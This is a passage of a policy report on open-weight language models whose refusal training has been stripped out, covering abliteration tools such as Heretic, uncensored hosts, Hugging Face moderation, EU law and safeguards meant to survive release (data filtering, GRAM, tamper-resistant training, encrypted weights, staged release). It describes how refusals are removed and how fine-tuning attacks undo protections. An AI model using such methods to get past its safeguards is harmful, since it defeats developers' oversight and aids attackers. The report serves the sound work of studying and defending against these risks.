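Licences have had little effect on these sites. Of the 98 open models that Lin and colleagues found behind them, 25 had licences that restricted commercial use, and 25 of the 52 sites broke those terms. Developers who ignore a restriction on commercial use would probably also ignore a requirement to run a filter. Others may never learn of a restriction because, as Tse and colleagues point out, limits on a model's use often disappear when someone modifies it and uploads the new version.

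### Renting a model from a host

An inference host can filter more widely than a single app developer, because one filter on its servers can cover every app that uses them. Hosts have the most influence over the largest models, which need expensive hardware. But stripped models are often small enough to run without a host. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found that 41% of the stripped models and related files they collected had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that many home computers can run.

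Some hosts compete by offering fewer restrictions. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones such as Claude and others it advertises as uncensored, one of which costs $0.20 per million input tokens. Venice has also added to the supply of stripped models by paying a well-known producer of them to make one from a model by the French company Mistral. Venice reports that this model refuses only 2.2% of the time, and other people have put 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face.

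Customers can also switch hosts easily. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* advertises a single connection to abliterated models (models whose weights have been edited to remove refusals) from several hosts, with automatic switching between them. If one host added a filter, a customer could move to another host without rewriting any software.

Some people want fewer refusals for legitimate reasons. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to respond to an attack on its systems after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Network defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers, so a filter that applied the same strict rules to every customer would block both.

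### A stripped model sold with a separate filter

The start-up Abliteration sells almost exactly the setup that would replace refusal training with a classifier. It pairs a model stripped of its refusals with a separate filter, and lets each customer decide what the filter blocks.

Abliteration made its latest model by finding and removing the mechanism behind refusals in Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that Abliteration says the edit left the model's reasoning and coding ability unchanged. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Abliteration was selling its version by the end of that month.

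The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, describes the filter. A customer writes a policy for each project, and the gateway applies it to every request, with five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Allow | A security team asks for code to test a known software flaw |
| Refuse | Someone asks for help harassing a coworker |
| Rewrite | The gateway removes the insults from an angry customer's message |
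| Redact | The gateway hides a patient's personal details before the model receives the text |
| Escalate | The gateway passes the request on, presumably to a person |

The gateway also records a reason for each decision and sends it to the customer's own logging system.

The design has an advantage over refusal training. A company can use one model for both its security team and its customer-service page, allowing requests for attack code from the first and blocking them on the second. A refusal-trained model would need some reliable way to tell the two settings apart. The gateway can also rewrite or redact messages, while a simpler filter can only block or pass them. But in the examples these edits are to the user's message, so they don't enable the model to write a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details.

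Both the policy and the software affect whether the gateway stops as many harmful requests as GLM-5.3's refusals did. To find out, a customer would have to test both safeguards on its own traffic at the same false-alarm rate.

The main weakness is that the customer writes the policy, so a company that wanted to produce phishing emails could write one that allows them. Abliteration sets two limits of its own. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, though it's unclear from the article whether the model or a filter enforces this.

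As the host, Abliteration could add more limits, check who its customers are and close accounts. But it advertises that it keeps no customer data by default, and the logs go to the customer. This is good for privacy, but it leaves the company with less evidence for spotting a customer who misuses the model over weeks.

Anyone who objects to the gateway can avoid it. In November 2026, other stripped versions of GLM-5.3 were available on Hugging Face.

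### How many stripped models are there?

Garcia and colleagues at the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for stripped models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used keywords in several languages and also collected everything from 15 prolific accounts. This gave them 17,727 candidates, which they sorted with GPT-5. About 30% were irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

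A repackaged copy is usually a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers with less precision so that the model takes up less memory and runs on an ordinary computer. The people who compress models are mostly different from those who remove the refusals, only 24% of whom also published compressed copies.

Producers published about 89 original models with refusals removed each month before a tool called Heretic appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Removing refusals had previously required some knowledge of how language models work, but Heretic reduced the job to one command.

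Other counts differ because they measure different things.

| Source | What it counted | When | Number |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Garcia and colleagues | Original stripped models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Originals and repackaged copies | Same period | 11,635 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without effective safeguards, including copies | Up to July 2025 | 11,598 |
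| Transformer, a news site | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | On the site in July 2026 | More than 6,500 |

The second and third figures are almost the same by coincidence. Lin and colleagues used a wider definition that includes models that never had refusal training. Their most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is an ordinary model with nearly 20 million downloads. It isn't a stripped model in the usual sense because it had no refusals to remove.

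The two groups also searched differently. Lin and colleagues used software that classified models from a network showing which other models and training data each was made from. If someone took a model without safeguards and trained it on harmful text, for example, the software would probably classify the result as unsafe too, even if its description didn't mention this. Among models that people had already labelled, about 99% of those the software classified as uncensored were uncensored. The researchers also tested 84 of the models it found and judged all of them uncensored. Garcia and colleagues did not have people check GPT-5's labels, so the error rate of their count is unknown.

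The figure in Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) is lower partly because it covers only models that had one of those tags and were still on the site in July.

### What people build with them

Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub for apps that use or recommend a stripped model. They found 1,643 and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. The rest could have harmless or harmful uses. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each.

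The 25% figure depends heavily on the definition, which covers apps for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also apps whose content takes advantage of the missing safeguards. A language model again made these judgements without a human check. In an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals reviewed a smaller set of 229 GitHub apps and classified only 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. Apps may have become more harmful since then, but the figures don't show a trend because the two studies used different search terms and definitions.

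Most of the apps probably have few users. GitHub users can "star" a project they like, and the 1,643 apps had about 11,600 stars between them, an average of seven each. But an attacker who builds a tool for personal use doesn't need it to be popular.

### What model hubs remove

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker. A model can lack refusals without being designed for any of these purposes. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, says removing refusals just "turns a model into an answering machine".

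In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. The person who uploaded it still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3 without that phrase in its name. If Hugging Face removed the first version because of its name, the policy mainly affects how people market their models, and the company applies it inconsistently, because other models openly advertised for attacks were still on the site in November. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one and left the others.

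Part of the explanation may be that Hugging Face relies on users to report problems and, according to Lin and colleagues, does not check for such models in advance. Of the 11,598 models in their collection, 1,916 (16.5%) had a label warning that they were not suitable for all audiences, which the researchers treat as evidence that Hugging Face had flagged them for breaking its policy. The labelled models were still on the site, so 16.5% is not a removal rate. The collection may also have missed models that the company had already deleted.

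A hub could do more by testing the models it hosts. Lin and colleagues thought it would be impractical to install and test more than 700,000 language models at ten minutes or more each. At ten minutes each, the work would take one computer about 13 years, but 1,000 computers only about five days. Testing would take longer than installation, and the largest models need much more powerful machines. Still, a large company could probably afford to test new uploads, and the chip maker Nvidia has announced that it is buying Hugging Face. The harder problem is that a test can show whether a model refuses, but Hugging Face's policy depends on what someone designed the model for.

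### Why removing one copy rarely works

Each repackaged copy makes a stripped model harder to remove. Suppose a hub finds and deletes any given copy with probability *r*, independently of the others. Its chance of deleting an original and all *n* of its copies is

r^(n + 1)

If r is 90% and there are two copies, the chance is 73%. One prolific producer's models had about nine copies each, which would lower the chance to 35%. Copies often have similar names, so a hub that found one could search for the rest and do better than this.

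Other hubs may keep the model even if Hugging Face deletes every copy. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other sites. Most of these were on two Chinese hubs, OpenCSG and ModelScope. After the researchers reported their findings, OpenCSG and another hub, WiseModel, promised to improve their services.

Garcia and colleagues found that repackaging is much more concentrated than production. They counted at least 1,055 producers, most of whom had published only one stripped model, but three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. Removing those three accounts would eliminate more copies than removing hundreds of small producers. One of the three, which had published 936 copies, is already gone from Hugging Face. Garcia and colleagues say further copies of its models remain elsewhere, but don't say how many. Other people can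 repeat the compression with automated software, so the effect of removing accounts might not last.

Even a temporary removal could put off casual users. About 43% of the GitHub apps mention Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with a single command, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new apps began rising quickly in mid-2025, as Ollama's collection of models grew and several months before Heretic increased the supply. This suggests that convenience matters more to app developers than the number of available models, although the timing alone can't prove it. If Ollama stopped offering the most popular stripped models, determined developers could still find them, but some others might not bother.

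Hugging Face is also a host. The image editors that AI Forensics tested were *Spaces*, apps that run on Hugging Face's own servers (Loupia, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, 2026). The company could put a filter on these apps without controlling anyone's downloaded copy. After the study, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the French police service that handles reports of illegal online content.

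### Harms that need an audience

A social media platform can act against harmful output regardless of which model produced it, but only if someone posts it there. Platforms are therefore useful against sexual deepfakes, which do much of their damage when other people see them. Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026) describes research that linked 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, to nudification services.

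Platforms can use most of their usual methods, but hash lists are less useful against AI-generated images because each new image is missing from the list at first. Labels that identify AI-generated images don't help much either. Tse and colleagues note that people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out or remove such labels.

Another difficulty is that a classifier may recognise that a picture shows a naked person, but it can't tell from the picture whether the person consented. That doesn't matter on a platform that bans all nudity, but one that allows adult content may have to wait for the victim to complain.

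Let s be the share of the harm that depends on moderated platforms, R the platforms' recall for this type of content, and e the share of that harm that happens before removal. The share of harm that platforms prevent is roughly

s × R × (1 − e)

With invented values of 80%, 70% and 25%, platforms would prevent 42% of the harm. Better detection or faster removal would increase that share. Platforms would prevent much less if people shared the pictures mainly in private groups, or if someone threatened to publish a picture and sent it only to the victim.

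If someone uses a model to write malware, s is close to zero, because the attacker has no reason to post the code on Facebook. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Once researchers removed its restrictions, the model also complied with every harmful request in a separate test. If attempts succeeded independently, ten of them would produce at least one working attack about 72% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because the model may fail repeatedly on the same difficult flaws. The best protection against these attacks is to fix the browser, since no content moderator will see the code before the attacker uses it.

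Some private uses still pass through a platform. Garcia and colleagues found 110 GitHub projects that connect stripped models to the messaging service Telegram as chatbots. Telegram could suspend the bots' accounts. That would cut off people who don't know how to run a model themselves, but the people who built the bots would still have the models.

### What the law requires after release

An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. App developers and hosts are the easiest to enforce it against because they have names, customers and payment systems. To comply, the developer of an image editor might add a filter, choose a model that won't produce such images, or stop serving people in the EU. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home will be much harder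 to detect, unless they share the results. As of early December, the ban had applied for only a few days, so it was too early to judge whether it works.

The AI Act also puts some duties on "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose models. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, even if the weights are open. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

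It is unclear whether stripping a model of its refusals meets that condition. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the edit hardly affects a model's knowledge but can make the model far more likely to share it. A regulator could therefore argue that the edit significantly increases the systemic risk of a very capable model such as GLM-5.3. The argument would be much weaker for the small models that make up a large part of the supply. Even where the duties applied, many of the people who strip models would be difficult to find because they publish under usernames and have produced only one stripped model.

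Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. Chinese standards officials recommend that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and tell users about the risks of the models they download. Such rules would help well-meaning operators understand what they need to do, but anyone could ignore them.

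When Wright reported on Abliteration in September 2026, no US federal rule required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The government had set up a voluntary check of new models before release but exempted open-source ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it "alarming" that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. A company like Abliteration would be fairly easy to regulate because it runs the model on its own servers. A law could require it to keep certain filters on for every customer, whatever policy the customer had written.

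## Can a safeguard be made to stay with the weights?

To work on a model that someone runs at home, a safeguard must be part of the downloaded file, or the file must be useless without it.

The most durable method so far is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, because nobody can recover knowledge from a model that never learned it. This works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge, and a user can get around it by putting the missing information in the prompt. Encryption could in theory force every user to run a moderation classifier, but nobody has shown this working on a model close to the size of the best ones.

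### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in place. *Pretraining data filtering* removes documents on a dangerous subject before the model trains on them. Developers can find these documents with a classifier much like the ones platforms use to moderate users' posts. Because this classifier runs before training, a person who downloads the model has no classifier to switch off.

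O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a two-stage filter to try to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Software first searched each document for about 6,000 terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents passed this check and were kept. A small classifier then scored the rest and removed those above a threshold, so a leaflet about covering your cough could stay while instructions for creating a pathogen would be removed. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model did.

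The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the filtering. For most of the training text, the team skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the documents. The filtered models scored close to random guessing on a test of background knowledge for biological weapons, and about as well as the unfiltered model on most general tests. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, using only the word search for all of the training text slightly lowered scores on a general knowledge exam.

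O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology papers over 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text. The filtered models improved but still performed worse on the subject than the unfiltered one. The team also tested *circuit breaking*, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal activity on forbidden subjects. Models protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the same attack.

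Fine-tuning on harmless data did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. A shop that fine-tuned a filtered model on customer conversations would therefore not accidentally restore the missing biology knowledge, though it could still weaken the model's refusals on other subjects.

However, the longest attack took only about 0.06% of the computing used for the original training, because it used about 1/1,800 as many tokens and each token takes roughly the same computing to train on. That is a fifteenth of the computing the developer would use for the filter's classifier. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but puts the cost of one adversarial training run in its own experiments at about $50.

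O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. The papers and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and real weapons instructions would probably be harder to collect. An attacker could run a similar filter over public web text and keep what it removes, but most of that would be ordinary biology.

### When the user supplies the missing facts

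A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Connecting the model to a search engine could have the same effect.

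Circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

This test made the attacker's task easy because each abstract contained the answer. A real project would involve finding the right papers, noticing contradictions and fixing failed experiments. Human experts search for information in their field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

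Filtering also does little about harms that need no special knowledge. Models trained on text without toxic material can still produce toxic replies, and they don't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. For example, a model can explain how to con an elderly neighbour without having trained on any rare document. Hacking is a harder case, because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Even a well-filtered model would therefore need another safeguard against most of the requests that refusal training now covers.

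### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's experience with its open-weight gpt-oss models seems to contradict these results. Before releasing them in August 2025, the company tried to estimate how dangerous the larger one could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

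The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology version improved a great deal, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The hacking version barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score, and neither the original nor the hacking version could break into the simulated networks without hints. An internal safety group at OpenAI concluded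 that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either subject.

A test like this estimates how much harm would follow if all the refusals disappeared, but it adds no protection. A reassuring result depends on the model's limited ability, so it becomes less relevant to each more capable model. The test could also underestimate a determined attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and that putting the filtered documents back might have increased the model's abilities. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

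The apparent conflict over filtering comes from a side experiment by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, the models did about equally well on biology. The researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

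This is weak evidence against filtering. A model trained on 50 documents containing a fact instead of 100 will probably still learn it, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything its word search caught. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in many other ways, while *Deep Ignorance* compared models that differed only in the filter.

Milder filtering may have milder effects. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Their model kept its useful abilities, but its accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by only about a third.

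### Removing more than a filter can

Some newer methods do more than leave documents out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model to become worse at predicting it. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce prediction errors, but at intervals they reversed the direction of the change for medical text, so that the errors grew. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring a 1-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one.

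Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it. A developer that wanted one model for a vetted virology laboratory and a safer one for everyone else would have to train both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that avoids training two models. It gives each sensitive subject its own small group of extra neurons. When the model trains on virology, most of the learning goes into the virology neurons. The developer can later delete those neurons from a copy of the model, publish that copy and keep the complete model on its own servers.

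The tests of GRAM used a model with 800 million parameters and covered four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Deleting a subject's neurons worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the removal held up well against malicious fine-tuning. GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, which is useful because no classifier labels everything correctly.

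But Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not used GRAM in any Claude model. The tests measured how well the model predicted text rather than what it could help someone do.

All these methods might become more or less effective as models get larger. In GRAM's tests on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost more knowledge of the removed subject relative to an unfiltered model and recovered less of it under attack, but they still knew more about it than smaller models did. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy the AI company Thinking Machines published in July 2026, raises the possibility that a capable model could work out the missing facts by general reasoning. Tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters can't rule that out for a model with hundreds of billions.

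### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer has to filter data before pretraining, so the method is no use for a finished model. *Tamper-resistant training*, such as TAR, is meant for that case. In simplified form, it tries to minimise

H(attack(θ)) + λ × G(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, H is the harmfulness of the model after a simulated attack, G is the loss of general ability, and λ sets how much that loss matters.

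The model learns to resist the attacks used in this training. Casper and colleagues point out that existing methods use only a narrow range of attacks. Real attackers can choose different data, train faster or longer, or edit the weights directly, as the researchers who broke the hardened Llama models did.

Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues report that even the best have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because each training step uses several examples. At 16 per step, 300 steps would use 4,800. But many methods failed within dozens of steps, and the ones that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly for this reason,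 and because it needed a lot of compute and was hard to get working.

Many of these methods also hide knowledge instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have undone "unlearning", which is supposed to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model, by training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Roland and colleagues tested an unlearning method alongside GRAM and found that, after malicious fine-tuning, the unlearned model had nearly as much knowledge as one that had never undergone unlearning.

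### What would make a classifier unavoidable?

A developer could instead leave the model's knowledge intact and try to prevent anyone from running the model without a classifier. That would require several locks, each of which would limit users' freedom to some degree.

| Step | What it would require | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights only in encrypted form | A system for issuing keys | The ability to inspect the weights |
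| A secure chip holds the key and decrypts the weights in protected memory | Special hardware | Free choice of computer |
| The chip runs only software that the developer has approved, including the classifier | A check each time the software starts | Free choice of software and filtering policy |
| The software releases a reply only after the classifier has passed it | Enough protected memory for both models | Unfiltered answers |
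| The chip rejects altered weights | A check on the weights themselves | Fine-tuning without permission |

The last step matters because a user who could retrain the model might teach it to answer in a code that the classifier can't read. The other steps are just as necessary. If the chip accepted any software, for instance, a user could run the decrypted model without the classifier.

The locks would also have to hold on every machine, because one person who extracted the decrypted weights could publish them for everyone else. If each of *n* machines independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

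1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 10,000 machines has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 63%. A hosted model's weights can be stolen too, but they are stored in far fewer places.

Researchers have worked on parts of this system. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes Deep-Lock, an early method for encrypting a model's parameters so that only people with the key can modify it. Tse and colleagues discuss keeping the keys on the graphics processor, but say nobody has demonstrated these approaches at the scale of the most capable models. Casper and colleagues expect that many smaller developers won't be able to use the approach because it requires secure hardware.

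*Homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, would avoid the need for the special chip. The developer could publish an encrypted model that only it can encrypt prompts for. Every user would have to send each prompt to the developer, which could run a classifier on it before encrypting it. But current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, more than 3,000 times as many.

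A developer could also keep a few layers of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest. The user's computer would have to contact the server for every token, which would slow replies. If the hidden part were small, an attacker could probably reconstruct it.

Casper and colleagues don't count any of these arrangements as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. A locked chip might still let a hospital keep patients' records on its own premises. But researchers could not study the model's internal workings, and a group wanting to adapt it to a less common language would need the developer's permission. If the developer closed down or withdrew the keys, users could lose the model.

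### Keeping control for a while

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first run the model on its own servers. During this *staged release*, it has the same powers as any other host. It can also give the model to people who protect computer systems before attackers get unrestricted copies.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled settings. GLM-5.3 had scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, so Z.ai could not have reassured people, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that closed models were already better at everything that mattered.

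Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of its weights, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. Concordia AI later wrote a risk management framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a fully independent observer.

Two weeks is a short time to repair software. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. If maintainers fixed half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, they would have fixed about 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. Users would still have to install the repairs.

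Z.ai acknowledged that its control would end once the weights were public, and Abliteration was selling its stripped version by the end of August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in more stages. A developer might begin with a small group of users, then offer monitored access to everyone, and publish the weights only if the evidence from each stage supports going further. Between the last two stages, it could let users fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, as Thinking Machines does with its Tinker service. This would give users much of the flexibility of open weights. Some might train away the model's refusals, but the developer could keep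 a separate classifier running and cut off anyone who misused the service.

Before releasing its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company trained versions of them that complied with harmful requests. These versions were no more useful for weapons or hacking than open-weight models already available, so the company published the original models' weights. It has not yet said what evidence would be enough to move a more capable model from one stage to the next.

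Comparing each new model with those already available can also let risk build up. If ten successive releases each score three points higher on a test of dangerous skills than the best open model before them, each increase looks small, but the tenth model scores 30 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute level of risk.
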